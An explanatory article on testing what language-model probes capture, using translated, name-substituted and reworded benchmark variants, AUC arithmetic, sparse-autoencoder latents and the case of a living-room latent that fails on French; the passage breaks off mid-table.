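# Translated, Name-Substituted and Reworded Benchmark Variants as Tests of What Model Representations Capture

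## Background: probes, features and surface cues

Translated, name-substituted and reworded benchmark variants are test sets that researchers make from existing labelled texts by changing their form, for example the language or the names, and keeping the labels. Researchers can use these variants to check probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing a text and predicts some property of the text, such as whether it mentions a living room or whether a machine wrote it.

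A probe can score well even if the model does not represent the property being probed. The probe may rely on a surface cue, a property of the text's form (a word, a name, the language, the length, a punctuation mark) that predicts the label in the training data but is not the concept behind the label. A variant changes the cue and keeps the concept, so the score on the variant gives some indication of which one the probe relied on.

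### Activations and probes

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector of usually a few thousand numbers. In the models discussed here, an activation depends on the token and everything before it, so the last token's activation can carry information about the whole text. In this literature, claims about what a model "represents" are mostly claims about what a researcher can recover from its activations.

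Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a tool for studying neural networks. They found that in image classifiers, the classes became easier to separate linearly from one layer to the next. Other researchers later applied the method to language models.

The recipe for language models is short. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, applied it to 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, mostly using Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google. They ran the model on every text and kept only the activation of the last token at one layer. They settled on layer 20, where ordinary probes did best. They then fitted a logistic regression to as many as 1,024 labelled examples per dataset. With x for the activation, the fitted probe computes

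p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

where p is the probability that the label is "yes". Training means choosing the weights w, one for each number in the activation, and the constant b, so that p comes out high on positive examples and low on negative ones. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting. A probe that works on the raw activation in this way is a dense probe.

The last token's activation reflects many things at once, including the topic of the text, its language and the last token itself. Logistic regression puts weight on whatever separates the two classes in the training examples, whether or not that is the concept the benchmark is named after. If the concept and a surface cue both separate the classes, the cue may well get most of the weight.

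### How AUC scores a probe

Kantamneni and colleagues score their probes by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1.0.

Suppose three positive texts get the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two negative texts get 0.6 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a positive with a negative. The positive text scores higher in five of them, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

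The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of positives a classifier catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, as the threshold for a "yes" varies. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) includes a short proof that the area under this curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so shifting every score by the same amount does not change it.

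Ties need a rule, because some classifiers give a score of exactly zero to a large share of the texts. The usual rule, which *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) sets out, is half credit:

AUC = P(positive scores higher) + ½ · P(both score the same)

This formula gives the AUC a classifier can reach using only a crude cue. Suppose the classifier checks only whether a certain mark is present, and a fraction a of the positive texts and a fraction b of the negative texts contain it. The formula then reduces to AUC = ½ + (a − b)/2. If 80% of positives and 20% of negatives contain the mark, the classifier reaches an AUC of 0.80 without using the concept.

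### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret, since the same one often goes up for several unrelated kinds of input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the activation in a form that people hope to find more readable. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the basic equations, which in simpler letters are

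h = f(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dh + d

The first line is the encoder. It turns the activation x into a much longer vector h, and the function f typically replaces negative values with zero. The second line is the decoder, which computes from h an approximation x̂ of the original activation. Training adjusts both to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total size of h, and it pushes most entries of h to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. (Later designs change f and the penalty, but the idea is the same.)

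Each entry of h is a latent, and a latent "fires" on a token when its value is above zero. Ideally each latent stands for one recognisable thing. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable latents from a one-layer language model, and others have since trained SAEs on much larger models. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, for their work on individual latents. That SAE has about 131,000 latents, and on average 114 of them fire on a token.

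With that many latents, automatic labelling is the only practical option. A language model receives excerpts on which a latent fires and writes a short description, such as "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". The description is a guess, so Dugan and colleagues test theirs by asking a model to predict from the description alone how strongly the latent fires on other documents. In their strictest setting, they discard every latent whose description yields poor predictions.

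### SAE probes and the hope behind them

An SAE probe uses latents in place of the raw activation. Kantamneni and colleagues compute each latent's mean value over the positive training texts and over the negative ones, and keep the k latents with the largest absolute difference between the two means. A latent that averages 4.0 on positives and 0.5 on negatives would rank ahead of one that averages 9.0 and 8.0. They then fit a logistic regression to the selected latents. They mainly use k = 16, which keeps the probe easy to interpret, and k = 128, which performs better. They also use k = 1 to test how well a single latent does.

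Their starting hypothesis was that such a probe would have an advantage in difficult conditions, such as few training examples, wrong labels or test texts that differ from the training texts. The reasoning is that a dense probe has thousands of weights to set and can combine many weak accidental correlations into a good score, while a probe with 16 latents has much less room to do this. If each latent also corresponds to a meaningful concept, the probe should rely on the concept the labels are about, and a person can check this by reading the latents' descriptions. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, similarly hope that classifiers built on latents could reveal spurious correlations before they cause trouble in use.

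Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024), in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, tested the idea by classifying prompts about biological weapons as harmful or harmless. They found a slight advantage for latents over raw activations, though on a single dataset. Dugan and colleagues provide more recent support from the task of telling human text from AI text. They fine-tuned a whole language model as a detector, and its AUC fell from 0.998 on texts like its training data to 0.856 on the most difficult of the new test sets. The AUC of a classifier on ready-made SAE latents fell only from 0.971 to 0.942. This is encouraging for SAEs, but the comparison is with a fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show whether a dense probe on the same unmodified model would have done just as well.

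Even without an experiment, the rule for choosing latents also gives a reason to doubt this hope, because it uses only the difference between the two classes. A latent for a surface cue can differ as much between the classes as a latent for the concept, and the rule will then select it.

### A latent for full stops

One of the 113 datasets contains texts by people and texts by ChatGPT-3.5, and the task is to tell them apart. Kantamneni and colleagues found a single latent that reached an AUC of 0.82 on this task. They examined the text on which it fires and found mostly full stops and other punctuation, so its automatic description, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", was misleading.

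Because the probe uses only the last token, this was a reason to check how the texts end. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. That difference probably has more to do with how the texts were collected and cleaned than with how people and ChatGPT write. By the formula for a yes-or-no mark, an AUC of 0.82 corresponds to a mark that is 64 percentage points more common in one class than in the other. The latent's values are graded, so this is only a rough guide to how lopsided the endings must be for punctuation alone to do this well.

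The dense probe, a logistic regression on the raw activation of the last token, reached 0.975 on the same task, but it also relied on punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues ran it over some 2.8 million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of general text. Most of the tokens with the highest average scores were punctuation, and six of the top ten contained a full stop. It is less clear how much punctuation contributed to the 0.975. The probe scored well above the punctuation latent, so it presumably used other information too, which could be something real about ChatGPT's style or further cues that nobody has identified.

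An SAE latent led the researchers to the problem, but they note that the check on the dense probe would have led to the same conclusion, so the latent's role is not in itself a point in favour of SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, take a similar view of their own work on detecting harmful intent. SAEs helped them find spurious correlations in their data that dense probes might otherwise have relied on, but they think they could plausibly have found the correlations by other means given more time.

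Text length can be a cue of this kind, as punctuation can. In three datasets of news articles, each labeled for a different news category, the same latent was the best single one, with an AUC of about 0.99. Kantamneni and colleagues classify it as a latent that responds to text length. Consistent with this classification, it also scored 1.000 on a dataset labeled for whether a text is short.

Other researchers have found similar problems with dense probes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that early probes for whether a statement is true failed even on negation. *False Sense of Security* (2025) attributes the success of probes for malicious prompts largely to instruction-like phrasing and trigger words. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that predict a language learner's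 proficiency. In one comparison, performance dropped by 37.9% when the test texts came from outside the training distribution, probably because the probes had picked up on the language and topic of the texts.

### Why held-out texts do not reveal the cue

All the scores on the ChatGPT dataset come from held-out texts, which the researchers did not use in training. This standard practice exposes a probe that has merely memorised its training examples, because it will do badly on new ones. But a probe that relies on a surface cue can still score well, because a random split leaves the same cue in both the training and test parts. If 80% of the AI texts in the training part end in a full stop, then about 80% of those in the test part will too, and a probe that detects full stops will get about the same AUC on both. Collecting more texts from the same source only makes the estimate of this misleading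 score more precise.

The problem is old in language research. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli et al., 2022) reviews many cases in which models did very well on random splits but failed elsewhere. One concerns natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first or contradicts it. Models could often get the answer from the second sentence alone. Crowdworkers had written the sentences and tended to use negation when they needed a contradiction, so words like "not" were clues to the answer.

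To reveal a cue, the test texts have to differ from the training texts by a covariate shift. Hupkes and colleagues define this as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), between training and test, while p(y | x), the rule linking an input x to its label y, stays the same. If the rule also changed, a low score would not count against the probe.

In a test for surface cues, the rule that maps the whole text to the label must stay the same, but the relation between the cue alone and the label must change for the test to be useful. This would be easy to arrange in the ChatGPT dataset. Removing the final punctuation and spaces from every text does not change who wrote it, and a probe that depended entirely on the final full stop would fall to an AUC of 0.5. Kantamneni and colleagues did not run this test, but they built shifted test sets for eight of their other tasks.

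## How a variant separates a concept from a surface cue

Many variants are made with label-preserving edits, which should leave the correct label unchanged. Removing the final punctuation from the texts in the ChatGPT dataset would be one example. The researcher trains a probe on the original set (the benchmark as published), then scores it on the edited texts. The score should fall if the probe relied on whatever the edit changed and stay about the same if it relied on the concept, as long as the language model still represents the concept when it processes the edited text. Much of the difficulty in interpreting the results comes from that last condition.

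### Removing a cue, reversing it or changing the label

An edit can stop a cue from predicting the label by making it the same in every text or equally common in both classes. A stronger edit reverses the cue. In the ChatGPT dataset, this would mean adding a final full stop to the human texts and deleting it from the AI texts. A probe that relies on full stops would then rank most human texts above most AI texts, and its AUC would fall below 0.5. That result is easier to interpret than a fall to 0.5, because garbling the texts can also lower the AUC to 0.5, but there is no obvious reason for garbling to push it much lower.

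Another approach is to change the label and keep most of the words. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones and vice versa. The workers had to keep the text coherent and make only necessary changes. In one review, the "worst" scene became the "wildest" and 3 stars became 8.

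Any text the workers leave unchanged now appears with the opposite label. For example, linear classifiers gave a high weight to the word "horror" as a sign of a negative review and to "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. A horror film is still a horror film after a worker has made its review positive, so changing the label reverses the association between "horror" and negative reviews.

Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier, a support vector machine, on weighted word counts from about 1,700 original reviews. It scored 80.0% on original test reviews and 51.0% on the rewritten ones. The classifier may still have learned something about sentiment, even though 51% is, as they note, the level of random guessing. A classifier that used only the words the workers left unchanged would repeat its old answers and score about 20%. The 51% score therefore suggests that the classifier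 used both surface cues and real sentiment words, which favored opposite answers on the rewritten reviews. BERT, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned on the same reviews, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%.

Their second dataset, for natural language inference, isolates the surface cue almost completely, because the cue is the wording of the second sentence. Workers kept the second sentence of each pair and rewrote the first sentence twice, once for each of the two labels that did not originally apply. A classifier that saw only the second sentences scored 69.0% on the original pairs but 15.4% on the rewritten ones, where always guessing the most common label would score 34.6%. The score is so low because the classifier gives the same answer whenever the second sentence is the same. An answer that was right for the original pair is therefore wrong for both rewritten pairs, and one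 that was wrong is right for one of the two, which predicts a score of (100 − 69.0)/2 = 15.5%.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, turned this kind of edit into a general recipe. For a test item x, a contrast set is a sample from

{(x′, y′) : dist(x, x′) < ε}

that is, a few items x′ that differ only slightly from x, together with their correct labels y′, which usually differ from the label of x. Experts on the dataset decide what counts as a slight difference. One item pairs a picture of two chow dogs with a sentence describing them, and changing "two" to "three" or "dogs" to "cats" makes the sentence false.

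Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. High consistency is hard to reach for a model that relies on a cue, because it tends to repeat its answer when the correct answer has changed. They tested a parser on pairs of phrases such as "demanded talks with great urgency", where the phrase starting at "with" modifies "demanded", and "demanded talks with local US commanders", where it modifies "talks". The parser gets about 96% of attachments right on a standard English benchmark, but it got both versions right in only 17.3% of these pairs.

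Across ten datasets, model scores were 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the contrast sets than on the original test sets. To check whether the edited items were simply harder, the researchers answered some of the items themselves on four of the datasets, and nobody answered items they had written. Their accuracy on film reviews was 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones. Their largest drop was 6.8 points, on a reading comprehension dataset where the model dropped 15.1, so the extra difficulty explains some of the model's drop there but not most of it.

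These experiments tested whole classifiers, but the same logic applies to probes. Label-preserving edits are practical because software can translate a text or replace words in it. Gardner and colleagues point out that label-changing edits are much harder to automate, because doing so usually requires a model that can already do the task.

### A worked example

A transfer score is the score on the variant of a probe trained only on the original set. A small calculation shows how much this score can misrepresent what the activations contain. Suppose that two coordinates of an activation matter for a task, one carrying the concept and the other a surface cue. Within each class, the coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The means for positive and negative texts differ by 1 on the concept coordinate and by 3 on the cue coordinate.

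For Gaussian classes like these, the best linear probe weights each coordinate by its difference in means, so its score is

score = 1 · concept + 3 · cue

Let d be the distance between the two classes' mean scores, measured in standard deviations of the score. The score of a random positive text minus that of a random negative one is then Gaussian with mean d and standard deviation √2. AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero, so

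AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

On the original set, the mean scores differ by 1 · 1 + 3 · 3 = 10. The standard deviation of the score is √(1² + 3²) = √10, so d is 10/√10, or about 3.16, and the AUC is 0.99. The cue coordinate alone would reach 0.98, so the concept adds almost nothing to the AUC.

Now suppose an edit makes the cue uninformative, so that it still varies from text to text but has the same mean in both classes. The mean scores now differ by only 1, while the standard deviation is still 3.16, so the AUC falls to 0.59. If the edit reverses the cue instead, the difference is 1 − 9 = −8 and the AUC is 0.04.

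In both variants, the concept coordinate separates the classes exactly as well as before. A probe trained on the variant with the uninformative cue would put all its weight on the concept. Its AUC on new texts from that variant, the refit score, would be 0.76. A low transfer score therefore does not show that the concept is absent from the activations.

| Test set | Difference in cue means | Transfer AUC | Refit AUC |
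|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Cue weakened | 1 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Cue uninformative, but still varying | 0 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Cue identical in all texts | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Cue reversed | −3 | 0.04 | 0.99 |

In the row for an identical cue, the probe adds the same amount to every text's score, so the concept alone determines the ranking. Deleting the cue everywhere can therefore lower AUC less than shuffling it between the classes. Accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on a threshold. If every text had the cue value typical of positives, nearly all scores would be above the old threshold and accuracy would be about 50%, even though AUC would still be 0.76.

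A transfer AUC of 0.5 is also ambiguous. It would occur in this example if the cue were only slightly reversed, with a difference in means of −1/3, because the cue would then exactly cancel the concept. A more complicated form of this cancellation probably explains why the support vector machine scored 51% on rewritten reviews.

The refit AUC of 0.99 in the last row is not evidence that the model represents the concept, because the new probe uses the cue with the opposite sign. Reversing the cue is informative in a transfer test, but a refit test needs a variant in which the cue no longer predicts the label in either direction.

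### What transfer and refit scores can show

The transfer score is mainly evidence about the probe. If it is low, the probe does not reliably detect the concept on texts like those in the variant, which is all that someone who wants to use the probe as a monitor needs to know. The refit score is evidence about the activations, and a high score means that a linear classifier can recover the label from the model's activations on the variant texts.

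Hupkes and colleagues describe a common argument in research on generalisation, in which a model's failure on new data is taken as proof that it did not learn the task as intended. Probing involves two trained systems, the probe and the underlying language model, and a researcher cannot tell from a low transfer score alone which of them is responsible. For this reason, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, both train and test their probes on altered text. Kantamneni and colleagues use shifted test sets to measure transfer.

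The two scores can differ a lot in practice. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained probes to predict how reliable a model's answers were. They kept the test sets fixed and varied the training data, so harder test texts cannot explain the differences. Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio, on which 0 is chance and 1 is the best possible score. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on middle-layer activations scored 0.63 when its training data came from the same dataset as the test texts. It scored between 0.26 and 0.35 when the training data came from a single other dataset for the same task or from different tasks. Since linear probes can still do well when trained and tested on each dataset separately, Stacey and colleagues conclude that the information does not disappear. What seems to change is how the activations relate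 to correctness. (Moving to a different dataset is a much larger shift than editing the wording of a text, so these numbers are not a forecast for the variants discussed here.)

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports cases of both kinds, although further training of the model, rather than edits to the texts, changed the activations. In one case, freshly trained probes also lost accuracy, so the information was gone. In the other, the existing probes failed but the information was intact. An affine map, which multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector, restored the probes' performance in all nine settings. Fitting the map required pairs of activations but no labels. Researchers could try the same with text variants, since each edited text can be paired with its original.

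The main combinations of scores allow the following readings.

| Transfer score | Refit score | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The probe relies on the concept, and the model represents it in much the same way in both sets. Or the probe relies on a cue that survived the edit. |
| Low | High | The probe relied on a cue that the edit removed or reversed. Or the model represents the concept in a different direction on the variant. Or the refit probe relies on a cue of its own in the variant. |
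| Low | Low | The model does not represent the concept on the variant, perhaps because it does not understand the text. Or it represents the concept in a form that a linear probe cannot read at that layer and token. Or the edit spoiled the labels, or there were too few variant texts to train on. |

The fourth possibility, a high transfer score with a low refit score, most likely means that the refit probe had too little data. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues had as many as 1,024 original texts for training but only 300 shifted test texts per task, which a refit would have to split between training and testing. A fair comparison would also train a probe on an equally small number of original texts.

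If the variant contains several edited versions of one text, the train-test split may put one version in the training set and another in the test set. A refit probe could then score well by matching the text. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids a similar problem by keeping all the queries written for one scenario on the same side of the split.

"High" and "low" in the table are relative. In the worked example, the model represents the concept equally well in both sets, but the refit AUC is 0.76 and the original AUC was 0.99 because the cue raised the original score. We should therefore expect a somewhat lower refit score after a successful edit, and that drop alone is weak evidence that the model represents the concept less well on the variant.

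### Controls

A classifier that uses only the words of the text, not the model's activations, gives a rough idea of how much of a probe's score surface cues can explain. If it scores nearly as well as the probe on the original set, a high probe score there is weak evidence that the model represents the concept. If the classifier still does well on the variant, the edit has left usable cues in place.

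Choo and colleagues used controls of this kind to study which capabilities a user's request calls for. Their probes predict three yes-or-no labels: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs any processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in an external system. They then collected 220 queries whose wording points to the wrong answer on one of the labels. In one query, the user gives the number of cables listed in a report titled "Current Stock" and then asks for that number. The title suggests that the request requires looking up live inventory, but the answer is already in the query.

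The control classifiers were trained on the same 1,600 queries as the probes. Two used counts of words and short character sequences, and another used sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate network that summarise a whole sentence. On the misleading queries, the probes on all four language models beat the strongest control by 19.55 to 23.64 percentage points, counting a query as correct only if all three labels were right. This is fairly good evidence that the probes used more than wording. The sentence embeddings make the comparison harder than word counts alone would, because they also capture some meaning.

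Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a different worry, that a powerful probe can learn a task by itself and owe little to the representation. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, a probe could do well by memorising that "walk" is a verb, without using anything about the word's role in the sentence. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang give each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising the tag of each word. They define

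selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe is about as accurate on the real tags but can memorise far more, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

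*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because random tags make the control task quite unlike natural language, since the best possible solution is to memorise the tags and make a default guess for unseen words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so selectivity does not isolate the probe's contribution.

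Researchers have adapted the idea to concept probes on current language models. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) randomises either the labels or the embeddings in the training and validation data and scores the probe on the original test set. According to the paper, a drop in score with random labels suggests that the probe depends on a meaningful mapping between embeddings and labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, goes further and takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

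A random-label control can't show whether a probe relies on a concept or a surface cue. If the texts in the ChatGPT dataset are given random labels, the final full stop no longer predicts the label, and a probe that relies on it falls to an AUC of about 0.5. The large gap between that score and its score on the real labels could be mistaken for evidence that the probe detects the concept. But random labels break the label's link to both the cue and the concept. The control can expose a probe that memorises, but telling the cue and the concept apart requires an edit that changes one and keeps the other.

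When both the transfer and the refit score are low, the model's own accuracy on the variant can help explain why. Researchers can prompt the model to do the task in words, on both the original and the edited texts. If it does about as well on both, it is unlikely that the model doesn't understand the variant, and the next step is to try other layers, other tokens or a non-linear probe. If it does much worse on the variant, lack of understanding becomes more plausible but isn't established, because a model can evidently answer wrongly even when a probe can read the right answer from its activations. Choo and colleagues found that all four of their models, when prompted with four examples, classified ordinary test queries substantially less accurately than probes on the same models' activations.

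### Why a high transfer score is not proof

An edit changes some properties of a text and leaves others alone, and any of the unchanged properties may be a cue. Translation roughly preserves a text's length relative to the other texts, so a probe that relies on length may do as well in French as in English. Replacing names leaves a text's length, punctuation and topic unchanged.

In the worked example, suppose the model does not represent the concept at all on the variant, so the difference on the concept coordinate is zero, while the difference on the cue coordinate shrinks from 3 to 2. The original probe's AUC falls only from 0.99 to 0.91. Someone who saw such a small fall would probably be misled into concluding that the probe had passed.

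*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a case of this problem outside language. Its probe reads the activations of a robot-control model to warn of failures. The probe was trained on episodes in which something blocked part of the camera's view, and its AUC on these was 0.972. Without refitting, its AUC was 0.689 on episodes with a shaking camera. This counts against the simplest explanation, that the probe responds only to the blocked view. But the paper notes that the probe might respond to degraded images in general, or to how far the task has progressed, and both could carry over from one condition to the other.

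Gardner and colleagues write that their contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A contrast set can show that a model makes wrong decisions near a test item, but it cannot confirm that all its decisions there are correct, because nobody can write out and label every possible edit. Gardner and colleagues say the same of ordinary test sets and other altered ones.

A researcher can test easily named cues, such as length, the final character or the presence of a particular word, by using each one alone as a classifier and measuring how well it predicts the label on the variant. If the AUC is close to 0.5, that cue alone is unlikely to explain a high transfer score. The test does not cover cues that nobody has thought of, or several weak cues that a probe combines.

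## Sparse and dense probes compared on eight variants

Testing two probes on the same texts holds difficulty constant, so a gap between their transfer scores is evidence about the probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared a dense probe with an SAE probe on eight variants. The dense probe mostly scored higher, although they had expected the SAE probe to transfer better because it has less room to pick up accidental cues. When they looked for the reason, they found a latent that detects living rooms almost perfectly in English texts but poorly in French ones.

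### The eight variants

| Original task | Variant |
|---|---|
| Does the text contain "living room"? | The texts in French |
| Does the text contain "social security"? | The texts in another language |
| Does the text contain "control group"? | The texts in another language |
| Is this historical figure male? | Altered names or cartoon characters |
| Is this historical figure American? | Altered names or cartoon characters |
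| Is this historical figure a politician? | Altered names or cartoon characters |
| Is this sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | A matched set from GLUE-X |
| Does this sentence answer this question? (QNLI) | A matched set from GLUE-X |

An earlier post about the project, which the same researchers wrote after a two-week research sprint, mentions tests in Spanish, German and French, so the other two phrase tasks presumably used Spanish and German. The post also describes the gender task's variant as a set of fictional characters, which suggests that the altered names belong to the nationality and politician tasks.

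Not all of these variants are strictly label-preserving edits. A translation keeps most of a text's content, but the original label records whether the text contains an English phrase. A French text will not normally contain the words "living room", so the label carries over only if we take it to mean that the text mentions a living room. The cartoon-character variant uses new examples instead of editing the original ones. A gender probe could do badly on these characters because the model has learned less about them, even if it represents gender the same way for everyone it has learned a lot about.

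CoLA and QNLI belong to GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks. GLUE-X, a later collection, tests models outside GLUE's distribution and takes most of its test data from other public datasets instead of editing GLUE's sentences. Topic, style and labelling habits can therefore all change at once. This makes the two sets realistic tests of transfer, but a low score on them doesn't show which change caused it.

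The original grammaticality labels are also doubtful. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with the published label on 25% of them. One sentence labeled "grammatical" is "An example of these substances be tobacco." The true error rate may be lower than 25%, since an earlier check with human judges found 13% disagreement. According to the post, the models' verdicts also depended on the prompt, which demanded correct punctuation as well. Even at a 13% error rate, a probe trained on these labels would partly learn the mistakes and then lose points on a cleaner test set for reasons unrelated to surface cues.

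The CoLA results also provide some support for the original hope about SAEs. The researchers found a latent that fires on ungrammatical text. Where the vote and the published label disagreed, this latent matched the vote more often than a probe with 128 latents, which in turn matched it considerably more often than the dense probe. A classifier that uses a single latent has almost nothing to fit, so wrong labels can't distort it much. Over all the sentences, however, the three classifiers were about equally accurate. The advantage also concerns wrong labels in training, which is a different problem from changed texts at test time.

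### How the probes did

As in most of the study, both probes used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Each probe trained on the original set and then scored 300 texts from the variant. The SAE probe used the Gemma Scope SAE with about 131,000 latents.

For two of the other difficult conditions, few training examples and unbalanced classes, Kantamneni and colleagues used a procedure they call a quiver of arrows. They picked the method with the best AUC on validation texts, first from the non-SAE methods alone and then with SAE probes included, and measured how much adding the SAE probes improved the test score. This procedure doesn't work for variants because validation texts from the original set can't show which method will transfer. The researchers therefore compared one dense probe directly with one SAE probe.

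The researchers chose this SAE because its latents had descriptions on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE latents. It was probably not the best SAE for probing. In their own tests, SAEs with more active latents per token made better probes, while the total number of latents hardly mattered. A denser SAE might have narrowed the gap a little.

The dense probe generally transferred better, the reverse of what Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had found on their single dataset. The researchers picked out "living room", politicians and QNLI as tasks on which the SAE probe did poorly. These include one task from each kind of variant, so translation alone can't explain the poor results.

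SAE probes already scored lower than dense probes on ordinary test texts, so a lower transfer score doesn't by itself show that they are more fragile. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, and a probe on its latents can't use what the SAE leaves out. In standard conditions, last-token SAE probes beat the alternatives on only 2.2% of datasets. To measure fragility, we need tasks on which both probes score about the same on ordinary test texts.

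The phrase tasks come closest to isolating the effect of changing the text. On the original texts, the dense probe had an AUC of at least 0.998 on all three tasks, and a single latent reached 0.999 on "living room", so any large gap on the French texts must come from the change of language. The politician task isolates this effect least well, because the dense probe reached only 0.750 on the original set. The label was hard to recover even with the original names.

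Both probes start from the same activations. If Gemma did not represent living rooms at all when it processed French, the dense probe would have had nothing to transfer either. Because the dense probe did better, some of the SAE probe's loss must come from the SAE or from the choice of latents. A refit score would help to separate these two causes. The selection rule compares mean values on the English training texts, so it can never pick a latent that fires only on French. The SAE probe would therefore fail even if the SAE contained a good French living-room latent.

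The evidence comes from one model and one SAE. The researchers repeated their other main comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B but left out the variants because of the extra work. Later users may not fill this gap, because *SAE Probes Benchmark*, a software package that makes the study's code usable with other SAEs, has settings for normal, scarce and imbalanced training data but none for shifted test texts.

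### The living-room latent

Latent 122774, the best single latent for the "living room" task, has an AUC above 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French ones. To find out why, Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the phrase "living room" into 15 languages and measured how strongly the latent fired on each. It fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one.

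This explains most of the fall, but the two French results aren't quite consistent. A latent that never fired on French would score every French text zero, so its AUC would be 0.5 with half credit for ties. If the latent never fires on the negative texts, it must fire on 28% of the positive ones, since ½ + 0.28/2 = 0.64. Context may explain the difference. The usual French word, "salon", can also mean a trade fair or a hairdresser's, and the model can't distinguish these meanings from a phrase alone. Some translations may also have kept the English words.

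Word order could matter too. According to Neuronpedia, the latent fires on about 0.005% of tokens. The probe uses only the last token, so a latent this rare could separate the English texts almost perfectly only if the positive ones end with the phrase or very close to it. A translator has no reason to keep the phrase there. If it moves to the middle of the sentence, both a dense probe and a latent will be much worse at detecting it from the last token.

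Neuronpedia lists three descriptions of the latent, each by a different language model: "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", "references to specific rooms in a house, particularly living rooms and parlors" and "mentions of living rooms or similar domestic spaces". They agree with one another and fit the English data well, but none mentions English. Someone who checked the probe by reading its latents' descriptions, as proponents of SAE probes recommend, would have had no warning that it would fail on French.

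### Removing the suspicious latents

Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations for the poor transfer. The SAE probe might include latents for surface cues that happened to predict the label in training, or its latents might be relevant to the task but fail to fire properly on the changed texts.

They tested the first explanation by pruning latents. For each of the three difficult tasks, they took the eight latents with the largest difference in means and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a description of each. They then had OpenAI's o1 rank the latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. In the prompt, they explained how the test texts would differ and asked o1 to put latents that looked spurious at the bottom. Finally, they built probes from the top-ranked latent alone, the top two, and so on up to all eight. If the low-ranked latents caused the poor transfer, leaving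 them out should raise the score on the variant.

These are the eight latents for "living room", with shortened descriptions.

| o1's rank | Latent | Description | AUC, English | AUC, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122774 | Living rooms or parlors | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 98707 | Settings, particularly indoor spaces; times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 100016 | Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
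| 4 | 7498 | Locations within a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 78823 | Places and attractions, particularly in travel | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 116246 | Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
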